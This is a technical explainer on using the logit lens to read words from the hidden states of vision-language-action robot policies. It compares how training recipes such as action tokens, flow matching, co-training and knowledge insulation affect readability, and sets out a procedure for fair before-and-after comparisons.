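# Reading words from the hidden states of robot policies: the logit lens before and after action training

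## What does the logit lens read from a robot policy?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text and produces text. A robot policy is a program that turns camera images, and usually a written instruction, into movements. Since 2023 many research groups have built robot policies by training an existing VLM further, on recordings of robots performing tasks, to produce actions. The result is called a vision-language-action model (VLA). *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, traces the name to Google DeepMind's RT-2 system.

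A VLA's backbone is the part it inherits from its VLM, chiefly a language-model transformer. The backbone originally produced words, but after robot training it produces motor commands or feeds another network that produces them. The logit lens takes a transformer's internal state after a middle layer and lists the vocabulary words closest to that state. It is one way to check whether the states of a VLA's backbone still resemble words.

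### From an image to token scores

A transformer works on a sequence of positions, each holding one vector. In text, each position corresponds to a token, which is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Images must be converted to the same form. *PaliGemma* (Beyer, Steiner et al., 2024) describes a VLM in which an image encoder turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 vectors, and a linear layer then converts each one to the length of a token's vector. The image positions come first in the sequence, followed by the words of the prompt. The transformer then applies the same weights to every position, whether it holds a patch of the image or a word.

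The vector at one position after a given layer is a hidden state. A layer does not replace the hidden state but adds to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, and leaving out some normalisation steps, the state after layer ℓ is

```
h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output
```

The attention block adds information from other positions, and the feed-forward block adds a transformation of what the position already holds. The state after layer 10 is therefore the original input vector plus everything the ten layers have added.

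After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state to a standard size (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row produces a score, or logit, for its token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A VLM producing text uses these probabilities to pick its next token.

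### The lens, with numbers

The logit lens carries out this last step early. For the hidden state h_ℓ after any layer, with W_U as the unembedding matrix, it computes

```
p_ℓ = softmax( W_U · norm(h_ℓ) )
```

The logit lens comes from nostalgebraist's blog post *interpreting GPT* (2020), about the language model GPT-2. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 has 48 layers, hidden states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. Somewhat later layers gave shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and the guesses improved from there. After "aut" in the phrase "an autoregressive language model", the early guess was "oreceptor" and the later one was "oregressive".

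Training does not guarantee readable words in the middle of the network, because it fits the unembedding matrix only to the last layer's output. According to the post, the words are readable there because layers that add to a state tend to leave it in the same coordinate system, and because a common training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. A network could depart from either tendency.

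As a toy example, suppose the vocabulary has three words, "plate", "cup" and "left", and a hidden state has two numbers. The rows of the unembedding matrix are (2, 0) for "plate", (0, 2) for "cup" and (−1, −1) for "left". Normalisation divides a state by the square root of the mean of its squared entries. At an image position that covers part of a plate, the state after layer 5 is (1, 1). Layer 6 adds (6, 0), giving (7, 1). The squares of 7 and 1 average 25, so normalisation divides by 5 and gives (1.4, 0.2). The score for "plate" is then 2 × 1.4 + 0 × 0.2 = 2.8.

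| After layer | State | Normalised | Scores: plate, cup, left | Probabilities: plate, cup, left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2, 2, −2 | 0.495, 0.495, 0.009 |
| 6 | (7, 1) | (1.4, 0.2) | 2.8, 0.4, −1.6 | 0.907, 0.082, 0.011 |

The lens cannot distinguish "plate" from "cup" after layer 5, but after layer 6 it assigns "plate" a probability of 91%. In a real model, the vectors have thousands of entries and the normalisation has learned scale factors. Researchers usually look at only the few highest-scoring tokens out of tens or hundreds of thousands.

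The meaning of a reading depends on the position. At a text position, training pushes the final state towards the next token, so the lens shows a prediction of that token rather than a label for the current one. Image positions have no such target because, as Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) point out in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, next-token training computes its loss only on the answer text. No term in the loss directly rewards the desired reading, such as a high probability for "cat" at a patch that shows a cat. The loss influences the patch's state only indirectly, through attention.

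Image positions are still partly readable. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) applied the lens to LLaVA, an open VLM, and found that on average 23.7% of the positions covering an object decoded to the correct object class in the best layer for each image. Choosing the best layer raises this figure, but counting only the class name lowers it, since a plate patch that decodes to "white" is a miss. In an example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), also on LLaVA, plate patches gave nothing informative until the middle layers and then decoded to "plate", "white" and "round", while hat and bowl patches gave the right noun from the earliest layers. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki found that the lens often works poorly on a newer VLM, Qwen2.5-VL, so a robot policy with unreadable image positions may have inherited them from the underlying VLM.

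In LLaVA, an image position cannot attend to the question that comes after it, so its reading depends on the image alone. In PaliGemma, Beyer and colleagues let image and prompt positions attend to each other in full. If a PaliGemma-based policy is told to "pick up the plate" and the logit lens gives "plate" at an image patch, the word may come partly from the instruction.

### Two ways of producing actions

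Kadam and Parsa sort the action outputs of VLAs into seven families. The most important difference for the logit lens is whether actions pass through the vocabulary.

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) represents robot actions with tokens from the language model's vocabulary. It describes each movement of the arm by its displacement along three axes, its rotation about three axes and the opening of the gripper, with an extra command that ends the task. It divides the range of each continuous quantity into 256 equal bins, so a movement becomes a string of bin numbers. In the paper's sample string, the displacement is 128, 91, 241. Each bin has its own vocabulary entry, called an action token. Brohan and colleagues trained two VLMs, PaLI-X and PaLM-E. PaLI-X already had a token for every integer up to 1,000, so they reused those. PaLM-E did not, so they overwrote its 256 least frequent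 tokens. *OpenVLA* (2024), which presents an open-source policy, also overwrites the least frequent tokens in the Llama tokenizer, which had only 100 places free for new tokens.

The lens works unchanged on this design, because the last hidden state still goes through the unembedding matrix. Its output needs more careful interpretation, though, because words and action tokens can appear together among the top tokens. In the PaLI-X version, for example, "128" could be a number or a displacement. On robot tasks, Brohan and colleagues restrict RT-2's output to valid action tokens, so the model can't output a word, however high it scores. The lens doesn't apply this filter, which is an advantage for reading words from the hidden states.

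The other design gives actions a network of their own, the action expert. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) starts from PaliGemma and sends the images and the prompt through its backbone. The robot's joint angles and a block of 50 future actions go through a second, smaller set of weights. The two sets interact only in the attention layers, where the expert reads from the backbone. The expert starts with random noise in place of the 50 actions and refines it into continuous values in ten steps, a method called flow matching. No vocabulary entry stands for any of these actions. *π0* does use the phrase "action token", but it means a slot in the sequence, not a vocabulary entry as in RT-2. Kadam and Parsa describe flow-matching experts as the current default in frontier systems.

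In π0, the lens can read only the image and prompt positions. The backbone's hidden states have 2,048 numbers and the action expert's have 1,024, so the unembedding matrix does not fit the expert's states. The matrix also plays no part in producing an action. The expert's attention in each layer uses the states that enter that layer, and π0 takes its output only from the action positions, so nothing uses the backbone's state after the last layer. That is the only state the unembedding matrix was originally applied to. A reading there could be fluent or garbled without affecting the robot, so only the earlier layers are worth reading.

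In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) adapted the logit lens to the states that produce the actions. Their "action lens" applies the policy's own action readout to intermediate states, which gives a provisional movement at each layer instead of a list of words. They use it to compare how far different instructions shift the movement, and caution that the readings are not calibrated predictions of what the robot will do.

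With either design, how much of the VLM survives also depends on the training recipe. A group can update the whole backbone on robot data alone (full fine-tuning), mix in image-text data (co-training), or block the action expert's gradients from reaching the backbone (insulation).

### Readable, present, used

We can ask a VLM what is in a picture and judge its answer, but a policy that emits only actions gives no text to judge. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) ask whether a policy trained to output only action tokens still chooses its actions through language-like representations. Their evidence comes mostly from value vectors, which are fixed vectors stored in the backbone's weights, rather than from hidden states. Some newer policies write a short subtask in words before they act, but that text is another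 output, and the hidden states behind the movement might still not be language-like.

A robot's behaviour is poor evidence of how its policy represents the words of an instruction. Jiang and colleagues tested four policies on LIBERO-Object, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm picks up a named object. All four succeeded at least 98% of the time with the usual instructions. When the researchers kept the scene the same but named a different object, also visible and within reach, the policies still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. The policies had succeeded mostly by recognising the scene.

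Three claims about a hidden state are easy to confuse. The state is *readable* as words if its top-scoring tokens, under a stated readout, fit the input. It *contains* a piece of information if some method can recover that information from it. The policy *uses* the information if changing it in the state changes the action.

A hidden state can contain information that the logit lens fails to show. In the logit lens post, nostalgebraist imagines a network that rotates its hidden states between layers. The rotation loses no information, but the unembedding matrix no longer decodes the states correctly. In the toy example, a quarter turn takes the plate state (7, 1) to (−1, 7), which the lens reads as "cup" with a probability of 94%. A later layer could undo the turn exactly, and a linear probe (a simple linear readout trained on labelled examples) could learn to find the plate in the turned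 states as easily as in the originals. So if "plate" drops out of the readings after robot training, the backbone may have lost the concept or moved it to a direction that the unembedding matrix does not pick out.

Decoding a word from a hidden state does not show that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues note that the decoded tokens are at most information one could recover from the state. Testing for use requires an intervention such as activation patching, in which researchers copy a hidden state from one run of a model into another and see whether the output changes. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives a language-model example using the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. The lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" only third for this state, but copying it into the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" changes the model's answer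 from "Rome" to "Paris". This shows that the model uses something in the state, although its answer was not the lens's top-ranked word.

A robot policy's internal states can also contain information that has little effect on its behaviour. In the experiments with swapped instructions, linear probes recovered the newly named object from the policies' internal states with high accuracy, but π0.5, a successor to π0 and the best of the four on this test, went for that object in only 13% of trials. The instruction still affected performance. When Jiang and colleagues replaced it with a random sentence, π0.5's success on the same set of tasks fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. Language affected how well the arm performed far more than which object it reached for, so a claim that a policy "uses" a word has to specify which part of the behaviour the word is supposed to control.

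## Which training signals tie the backbone to words in each recipe?

Training changes a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient of the loss lists how strongly each weight affects it, and a weight that cannot affect the loss has a gradient of zero. Robot training can therefore actively hold hidden states near words only if one of its losses depends on word scores, and some recipes have no such loss. We can trace the gradients to predict how readable the hidden states will be under each recipe, but we can only learn the size of the effects by measuring them.

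### Action tokens on robot data alone

OpenVLA and π0-FAST both output actions as vocabulary entries and learn from robot data alone. π0-FAST is a variant of π0 without the action expert, named after its tokenizer, FAST. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes FAST as rewriting each dimension of a block of actions as a sum of waves (a discrete cosine transform), rounding the result and merging frequent combinations into single tokens. A FAST token therefore encodes part of a whole trajectory, while an OpenVLA token encodes one number.

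The loss in both cases is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. A mask limits the loss to the positions that should predict a token, and on robot data the correct token is always an action token. Take one such position, with normalised final state h. Write w_v for the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token v, and p_v for that token's probability. The gradients are

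```
for the state h:     Σ_v p_v · w_v  −  w_correct
for the row w_v:     (p_v − y_v) · h        (y_v = 1 for the correct token, otherwise 0)
```

Training moves the state against the gradient, towards the row of the correct action token and away from the average of all rows, weighted by each token's current probability.

Suppose a research group takes the earlier toy vocabulary of "plate", "cup" and "left" and overwrites "left" with an action token. At a position whose normalised state is (1.4, 0.2), the action token is the correct output, but the model initially gives it 1% and "plate" 91%. The gradient for the state is (2.80, 1.15). Subtracting half of it moves the state to roughly (0, −0.38), where the action token scores highest, at 0.38, compared with 0 for "plate" and −0.75 for "cup". Real training adjusts weights instead of editing the state directly, but it pushes the state in the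 same direction. The late layers should therefore come to read as action tokens at positions that output actions.

The row formula also implies that the loss lowers the scores of words mainly early in training, while the model still gives them noticeable probability. Once nearly all the probability is on action tokens, p_v for a word is close to zero, so the loss barely changes that word's row in either direction.

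Image positions still receive a training signal only indirectly, through the later positions that attend to them. In the original VLM, some of those later positions were trained to predict words, so a patch state that already pointed towards "plate" helped the model answer "plate". In a policy that learns from robot data alone, no position is trained to predict words. Patch states can remain readable from the earlier training, but no training signal keeps them that way. The same layer weights process image and action positions, so changes that turn late states into action tokens at one position can make words harder to read at another.

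### Flow matching through the backbone

π0 has a single loss, the squared error of the action expert's flow-matching output. Computing it involves no vocabulary scores at all. Its gradients still enter the backbone, because the expert reads from the backbone in every layer. What it reads at each image or prompt position is a key and a value:

```
key   = W_K · norm(h)
value = W_V · norm(h)
```

The key of an image or prompt position determines how much attention an action position gives it, and the value is the content the action position receives. Black and colleagues list a π0 configuration with one key-value head per layer and 256 numbers in each key and each value. In each layer, the action expert therefore gets 512 numbers per position, computed from a hidden state of 2,048 numbers.

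A state's word scores are relevant to the expert's output only to the extent that the key and value weights happen to pick out the same directions. In the toy example, suppose the key is the first number of the normalised state, so the plate state (1.4, 0.2) gives a key of 1.4. The quarter turn that makes the lens read "cup" would change this state to (−0.2, 1.4), but the key would still be 1.4 if the key weights picked the second number instead. If the other weights were adjusted in the same way, the flow loss would stay the same.

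The flow loss neither prevents nor encourages such a turn, because the gradient is zero where the loss is flat. Any drift away from words has to come from changes that improve the actions, or from the noise and finite step sizes of training. This is a reason to expect less damage than "no loss on words" might suggest, at least after short training.

The last block is a special case, because nothing uses the backbone's state after it. In π0's 18-layer backbone, the last thing the expert takes is the set of keys and values that layer 18 computes from the states after layer 17. Three things follow under flow-matching training alone:

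- The state after layer 18 gets no gradient at any image or prompt position.
- The last block's query weights, attention output weights and feed-forward weights in the backbone get no gradient, and neither does the final normalisation. Its key and value weights do.
- The state after layer 17 gets a gradient only through those key and value weights, so at any training step the gradient on its normalised form spans at most 512 of 2,048 directions.

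A lens reading after the last layer thus comes mostly from old weights applied to new inputs. (Weights without a gradient can still shrink slightly if the training uses weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.) The states entering the block can drift, and no loss corrects the block's output, so a garbled reading there is weak evidence of damage to earlier layers.

In OpenVLA and π0-FAST, the final state at an image position is also unused, but training still changes the last block's weights because the positions that output tokens use the same weights. Final-layer readings at image patches can therefore degrade in both designs, for different reasons.

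### When the prompt's words move the lens

Robot training can also change the unembedding matrix. A transformer has a second matrix with one row per token, the input embedding, which turns prompt tokens into vectors. Gemma, the language model inside PaliGemma, uses the same matrix for both, while Llama 2, the language model inside OpenVLA, has two separate matrices.

In π0 the loss doesn't use the unembedding matrix, but the matrix shares its weights with the input embeddings, so training can still change it unless the group training the model freezes those weights. Gradients reach only the rows for words that occur in prompts, such as "pick", "up", "the" and "plate" in the instruction "pick up the plate". The lens could then give a different reading for "plate" at a patch whose hidden state had not changed. The nouns in the robot's instructions are the most exposed to this, and they are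 also the words a researcher would most want to look for.

In a flow-matching policy built on Llama 2, the unembedding matrix would get no gradient, so it would not change during action training. OpenVLA's unembedding matrix does change, following the row formula for token losses, so anyone comparing the model before and after training has to choose which version of the matrix to apply.

### Text targets during robot training

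Co-training restores a loss on words. For RT-2, Brohan and colleagues mixed the VLMs' original web data (question answering, captions, and interleaved images and text) with robot demonstrations, and sampled the robot data more heavily to balance each batch. On a web example the correct token is a word, so the gradient pulls the final state at that position towards the word's row in the unembedding matrix. The gradient also trains the same layers that process the robot's camera images. Rotating all the hidden states, which would not increase π0's loss, would now increase the loss on web examples unless the unembedding matrix rotated too.

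Web prompts and robot prompts still differ. RT-2's robot examples all ask what action the robot should take to carry out an instruction. A network could keep word-like states for captions and questions but switch to another format when the prompt has that wording. In a PaliGemma-based policy, even the states at image positions could switch, because those positions attend to the prompt. Fluent answers to web questions would then be weak evidence about the states that produce a movement.

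Training a model to produce text from the robot's own images narrows the gap between language training and action training, because the model must name objects in the same scenes in which it acts. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) trains its model to predict a written subtask, such as "pick up the pillow", from the robot's camera images and a broader command, such as "clean the bedroom". The model also predicts bounding boxes for the relevant objects before it predicts the subtask.

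π0.5 was trained in two stages. The first was 280,000 steps of next-token prediction on text, object locations and FAST action tokens, with no action expert. The second added a randomly initialized expert and ran for 80,000 steps on the token loss plus the flow-matching loss weighted by α = 10. Both stages included web data. Driess and colleagues describe the second stage as joint training, their term for letting the expert's gradients into the backbone. The original π0.5 therefore had a loss on words throughout, and a competing flow-matching gradient in the last 80,000 steps. The weight of 10 does not mean the flow-matching loss had ten times the influence, since the two losses are in different units.

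Robot tests are consistent with the idea that web data protects words the robot data does not cover. When Black and colleagues removed the web data from π0.5's training, its performance on household tasks in mock homes did not change significantly, but it became significantly worse at following instructions that named objects from categories absent from the robot data. The lens might show the same pattern, with co-training mattering less for "plate" than for the names of objects that appear in no demonstration. Behavioural tests cannot confirm this, because a policy could follow the name of a new object through states the lens doesn't decode.

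### Freezing and insulating the backbone

The surest way to keep the backbone's hidden states readable as words is to freeze the backbone and train only the action expert. The lens then gives exactly the same readings as on the original VLM for the same images and prompts. However, this approach scored 0% in experiments by Driess and colleagues. They argue that VLMs have not learned from robot data, so their unchanged states lack the information a good policy needs. They tested PaliGemma with an expert of about 300 million parameters, and a larger expert might extract more.

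Insulation instead lets the backbone keep learning, but not from the expert's gradients. The reason is that the expert starts from random weights, so its early gradients can disrupt backbone weights that already work. One of the insulation paper's comparisons supports this account. Transfusion, which generates continuous actions with the backbone's own weights and adds only small untrained projections, followed instructions better than π0, whose expert starts untrained.

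The method changes the attention layers, the only place where backbone and expert meet. Let b stand for positions that use backbone weights and a for positions that use expert weights. Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and A is the attention mask, which holds −∞ wherever one position may not attend to another. Driess and colleagues compute the attention weights P and the outputs E as

```
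[ P_bb   0   ]             ( [ Q_b K_bᵀ          0      ]       )
[ P_ab  P_aa ]  =  softmax ( [ Q_a sg(K_bᵀ)   Q_a K_aᵀ  ]  + A  )

E_b = P_bb V_b
E_a = P_ab sg(V_b) + P_aa V_a
```

The stop-gradient operator sg leaves a number unchanged when the network runs, but treats it as a constant when training computes gradients. The first row of P holds the backbone's attention to backbone positions, the only ones it attends to. The second row holds the expert's attention to the backbone (P_ab) and to itself (P_aa). Both the keys and the values that the expert takes from the backbone need the operator, because a gradient could flow back through either one without it. With sg applied to both, the gradient of the flow loss is exactly zero for every backbone weight.

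The operator affects only how the weights are learned, so it can't be detected in the running policy. An insulated model and one without insulation perform the same calculation if they have the same weights.

#### Why the backbone also learns action tokens

Driess and colleagues call the restriction sensible "if and only if" the backbone also learns to predict actions itself. Otherwise no loss would teach it to represent what the robot must do, and as far as the robot data is concerned it would be a frozen backbone. Their full loss for a block of actions a is

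```
L = − Σ_j M_j · log p(token_(j+1) | inputs 1…j)
    + α · M_act · ‖ ω − a − f(τ·a + (1 − τ)·ω) ‖²
```

The first term covers both words and FAST action tokens. In the second, ω is random noise, τ sets how much of it is mixed into the actions, and f is the expert's output. The masks M_j and M_act switch each term on where it applies, so a caption has only the first term and a robot demonstration can have both. Since the two terms now train separate weights, Driess and colleagues can set α to 1.

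The mask also prevents FAST positions and the expert's positions from attending to each other. Otherwise, the expert could copy the actions from the FAST tokens during training and learn little from the images. Both use the same backbone keys and values at the image and prompt positions. The token loss makes those keys and values useful for predicting actions, and the expert learns to use them. When the robot runs, it uses only the expert, without the FAST tokens.

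Insulation blocks only the gradient from the action expert. Token losses on action data still update the whole backbone and can move it far from the original VLM. If an insulated model learns from robot data alone, its backbone gets exactly the same gradients as π0-FAST on the same data, apart from side effects such as a shared limit on gradient size. The logit lens should then give the same results for both models. Any additional readability in an insulated model has to come from text targets.

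#### What the comparisons found

Several of the paper's comparisons show how the recipes affect the use of language, though none measures readability. Driess and colleagues tested each policy in ten trials per real-world task. When the task was to open a kitchen drawer and put objects in it, π0 and the jointly trained model without image-text data had trouble following instructions. π0-FAST followed them well but was slow and often failed to open the drawer. With image-text data, the jointly trained model could also follow instructions well, even without the stop-gradient. Removing that data hurt it more than it hurt the insulated model, which has the stop-gradient, so text targets and the stop-gradient seem to partly substitute for each other.

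Insulation also sped up learning. On a table-clearing task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance. Computing both losses costs about 20% more per step, which the faster learning more than repays. On DROID, a set of real tabletop tasks, the insulated model scored 0.55, π0 0.49 and π0-FAST 0.45, each with an uncertainty of 0.09, so the differences are within the noise. Success rates on the simulated LIBERO tasks were also close, except for π0-FAST:

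| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | LIBERO-90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 96.8% | 98.8% | 95.8% | 85.2% | – |
| π0-FAST | 96.4% | 96.8% | 88.6% | 60.2% | – |
| Insulated, trained on LIBERO only | 96.6% | 97.2% | 94.6% | 84.8% | 92.7% |
| Insulated, first trained on many robots | 98.0% | 97.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 96.0% |

Since policies can score highly on LIBERO-Object by recognising the scene, these figures are a poor guide to what happened to the backbone's words.

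In a later experiment, insulation also helped less when the model had text targets. Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues (2026), in *FineART*, trained a two-armed robot with and without insulation, and with and without a loss on written subtasks. Without the subtask loss, insulation raised average success over six tasks from 17.3% to 26.0%. With the subtask loss, insulation raised it from 24.7% to 28.0%, a difference that may be noise. If logit-lens readability follows the same pattern, the stop-gradient should matter most where text targets are scarce.

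Newer policies combine the same parts in a different order. *LabVLA* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first trained the VLM Qwen3-VL on FAST action tokens, then attached a flow-matching expert with insulation, which blocks the expert's gradients from reaching the backbone. Any change to the backbone in the second stage must therefore come from token losses.

### How the public π0.5 models were trained

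The name π0.5 covers several training histories. The model in the original paper received flow-matching gradients in its second stage. Physical Intelligence, which developed the model, calls the later insulated version "π0.5 + KnowledgeInsulation". In *openpi*, its public code repository, the company describes π0.5 as trained with knowledge insulation, so the weights it released are of the later version. Applying the lens to the downloaded base model therefore doesn't test the recipe in the original paper.

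Fine-tuning for a particular task can add another recipe. The repository supports only the flow-matching head for π0.5, for both training and inference, so its standard fine-tuning has no loss on action tokens or words. If the stop-gradient stays on, the backbone gets no gradient and is effectively frozen. Without it, the action expert's gradients enter the backbone as they do in π0, so the backbone is no longer insulated once fine-tuning begins.

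The version in LeRobot, Hugging Face's robotics library, has the same restriction. According to LeRobot's *π₀.₅ (Pi05)* model card, the library lacks subtask prediction and action tokenization because the original release left them out. Choghari and colleagues found that LeRobot's code did not support insulation either, and they had to add it themselves. If π0.5 were fine-tuned with that code without their change, flow-matching gradients would therefore reach the backbone unless the user froze it.

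Individual checkpoints also differ. Physical Intelligence lists its π0.5 model for DROID as fine-tuned with knowledge insulation but does not mention insulation in its entry for the LIBERO model. A lens result on the LIBERO model could reflect the insulated base training, the later fine-tuning or both. Comparing the LIBERO model with the base model would help separate the two effects.

### Predicted readability

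Two of the predictions in the table are close to exact. Logit-lens readings from a frozen backbone must match those from the original VLM, and readings from an insulated backbone trained only on robot data must match those from one trained on action tokens. The other predictions give only the direction of change, because we can't tell from the gradients how far the hidden states will drift. A short training run, or one with small updates, may leave most words readable under any recipe.

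| Recipe | Losses on the vocabulary | Predicted readability (not measured) |
|---|---|---|
| Action tokens, robot data only (OpenVLA, π0-FAST) | Action tokens | Action tokens replace words where the policy outputs actions, mainly in late layers. Words at image positions may persist, but nothing maintains them. |
| Flow matching only (π0) | None | Words drift without correction. The last layer is the least reliable place to look. |
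| Co-training with action tokens (RT-2) | Action tokens and words | Words survive on web prompts, and less certainly on robot prompts. |
| Co-training, then joint training with an expert (original π0.5) | Action tokens and words, including subtasks on robot images | Words survive on robot images too, with some disturbance from the expert's gradients. |
| Insulation, robot data only | Action tokens | The same as action tokens on robot data only. |
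| Insulation with co-training | Action tokens and words | The best among recipes that update the backbone, though below the original VLM if action tokens displace words. |
| Insulated base, then flow-only fine-tuning without a stop-gradient | None during fine-tuning | Starts at the base model's level and can drift as in π0. |
| Frozen backbone | None | Identical to the original VLM on the same images and prompts. |

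## How can readouts before and after robot training be compared fairly?

Researchers can measure how far each training recipe moves the hidden states by applying the logit lens to a VLM and to the policy trained from it. But the two models usually differ in other ways too. The prompt, the attention pattern and the meaning of some vocabulary entries may have changed, and each change can alter the readout even if the backbone's states are as word-like as before.

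### The basic procedure

The baseline should be the exact checkpoint from which robot training started. OpenVLA, for example, started from a Prismatic VLM, which already combined Llama 2 with two image encoders, as *Bridging the Semantic-Action Gap in Visual Token Pruning for Efficient VLA Inference* (2025) describes. A comparison with plain Llama 2 would mix the effects of image training with those of robot training. With the right pair, the comparison has five steps:

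1. Collect recorded camera frames with their instructions, and outline the objects of interest in each frame.
2. Run both checkpoints on the same inputs and save the hidden state after every layer at every position.
3. Apply the lens to each state twice, once with the checkpoint's own unembedding matrix and once with the base VLM's.
4. Score image, instruction and action positions separately.
5. Subtract the base VLM's score from the policy's for the same frame and layer. Average within each recorded episode first, then across episodes.

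The comparison needs recorded frames because two policies that each control a robot soon face different scenes. Jiang and colleagues likewise compared instructions at matched states instead of in separate runs. Averaging by episode matters because neighbouring frames are almost identical. A thousand frames from ten episodes are therefore closer to ten independent observations than to a thousand.

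In *From Recovery to Drop-off*, Hackett, Denis-Remillard and Cassou (2026) followed much of this procedure but replaced the logit lens with probes trained to recover depth. They ran the VLM Molmo2-ER and its robot-trained descendant MolmoAct2-LIBERO on the same frames and tested the image positions after each of 36 layers. Their score was the share of pixels whose estimated depth was within a factor of 1.25 of a reference estimate. The policy scored lower than the VLM at every layer, but the gap was 0.04 at layer 20 and 0.25 at the last layer, so a study of one layer could have reported slight or severe damage depending on the layer it used.

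Image, instruction and action positions need separate scores because a word means something different at each. At the word "bowl" in an instruction, the lens may return "bowl" only because the input vector is still present in the state. Only image positions inside the bowl's outline test whether the picture itself leads to the word. Action positions have no counterpart in the base VLM. The closest match is the last prompt position, where the VLM begins its answer and a token-based policy outputs its first action token. For a policy with an action expert, the comparison can cover only the image and instruction positions.

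### Two unembedding matrices

Robot training can change the hidden states, the unembedding matrix or both, and a single readout can't show which changed. In the earlier toy example, the row for "plate" was (2, 0), the row for "cup" was (0, 2) and the normalised plate state was (1.4, 0.2). Suppose training leaves the state alone but shrinks the "plate" row to (0.2, 0). With the policy's own matrix, "plate" now scores 0.28 and "cup" 0.4, so "plate" seems to have disappeared from the state. With the base matrix, "plate" still scores 2.8.

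Now suppose training rotates both the state and the matrix by 90 degrees in the same direction. The policy's own matrix still gives "plate" a score of 2.8, but the base matrix gives "plate" −0.4 and "cup" 2.8. Reporting only one readout would hide one of these two cases.

| Word found with the policy's own matrix | Word found with the base matrix | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The state still points to the word in the original way. |
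| No | Yes | The matrix changed, and the state still fits the old one. |
| Yes | No | The state and the matrix moved together. |
| No | No | The information is gone, or it lies in a direction that neither matrix picks out. |

How much the choice of unembedding matrix matters depends on the model. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) compared PaliGemma's input embeddings, which also serve as its unembedding matrix, with those of policies built on it. In two π0 policies, the average cosine similarity between matching rows was 0.999999, with a standard deviation that rounds to zero at six decimals. With so little spread across 257,152 rows, no row's similarity can be below about 0.9997. Every row, including those for nouns used in robot instructions, therefore kept almost exactly its original direction, and the two matrices should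 give nearly the same readout unless the rows changed in length.

In two π0.5 policies the average similarity was 0.946, and for about 1% of tokens (between 2,200 and 2,600) the nearest row in the policy no longer belonged to the same token. The averages matched to six decimal places even though the policies had learned different tasks, so nearly all of the change must have come before the task-specific fine-tuning. For π0.5, the two readouts will probably differ for some words.

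The final normalisation should come from the same checkpoint as the matrix, since its learned scale factors and the matrix work as a pair. Normalisation can also change word scores when training alters a part of the state that no word's score depends on directly. Suppose a plate state is (7, 1, 0) and the third number is such a part. If training raises it to 12, normalisation divides the state by 8.0 instead of 4.1, and every word score falls by about half. The words keep their order, but their probabilities move closer together.

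Researchers can also apply the logit lens to the change in hidden states. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) does this with a language model, subtracting its hidden states before fine-tuning from those after it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) does this at every layer and adds a corrected lens calculated from the base model, which is a precedent for holding the readout fixed. On a robot policy, this would show which tokens the training pushed the states towards. Normalisation discards the length of the difference vector, so a tiny shift can look as clear as a large one unless researchers also report that length.

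### Vocabulary, prompt and attention

Researchers need to label the vocabulary entries that a policy uses for actions before they score any readouts. In one test, *Actions as Language* (2025) mapped the digits 0 to 9 to ten unused entries in Gemma 3's vocabulary, which researchers can easily set aside. In *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025), the policy writes a displacement such as 0.0312 in ordinary characters. A "3" could then be part of a movement or of a number in a sentence, so digits need their own category. PaliGemma also has 1,024 tokens for image locations and 128 for object outlines, according to Beyer and colleagues. These are neither words nor robot actions, and researchers who counted all "non-words" together would mistake them for an effect of robot training.

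The same labels should apply to both checkpoints. In the base matrix, the vocabulary entries that the policy uses for actions still have the rows of rare or unused tokens. If they appear in the base readout of a policy state, they may reflect action training, even though their printed names look like noise.

A changed prompt can also alter the readings. Researchers can separate the effect of training from the effect of wording by running both checkpoints on both a robot prompt and a plain caption prompt. If attention is causal (each position attends only to itself and earlier ones), text can affect image positions only when it comes before the image. The Qwen prompts in *Encoded but Unused* put a system message before the image, so leaving that message out for one of the two models would make the comparison unfair.

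Robot training can change which positions attend to one another. *Look Before Acting* (2026) describes policies that keep causal attention on the prompt but let action positions attend to one another in both directions, so that the policy can predict the actions in parallel. In that design, image positions remain comparable with the base VLM, but action positions do not. If a policy lets image positions attend to the instruction but its base VLM did not, the simplest remedy is to give both models an instruction that does not name the bowl. For causal models that place the image before the instruction, an exact check is to change the instruction and confirm that every image reading stays the same. If a reading changes, the code contains an error or the attention is not causal.

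### Images that are hard to read from the start

A policy can inherit unreadable image positions from its base VLM, where they are common. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tested 15 VLMs and found that the logit lens gave a fitting description for only 24% of image positions on average across layers. In all nine models they trained themselves, the share was below 25% in early layers, though in some of the models it reached 60–80% in late layers. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), patches in an ordinary VLM often decoded to a comma, "a" or "in". After the researchers removed a shared text-related component from the hidden states, the same patches decoded to words such as "bench" and "refrigerator".

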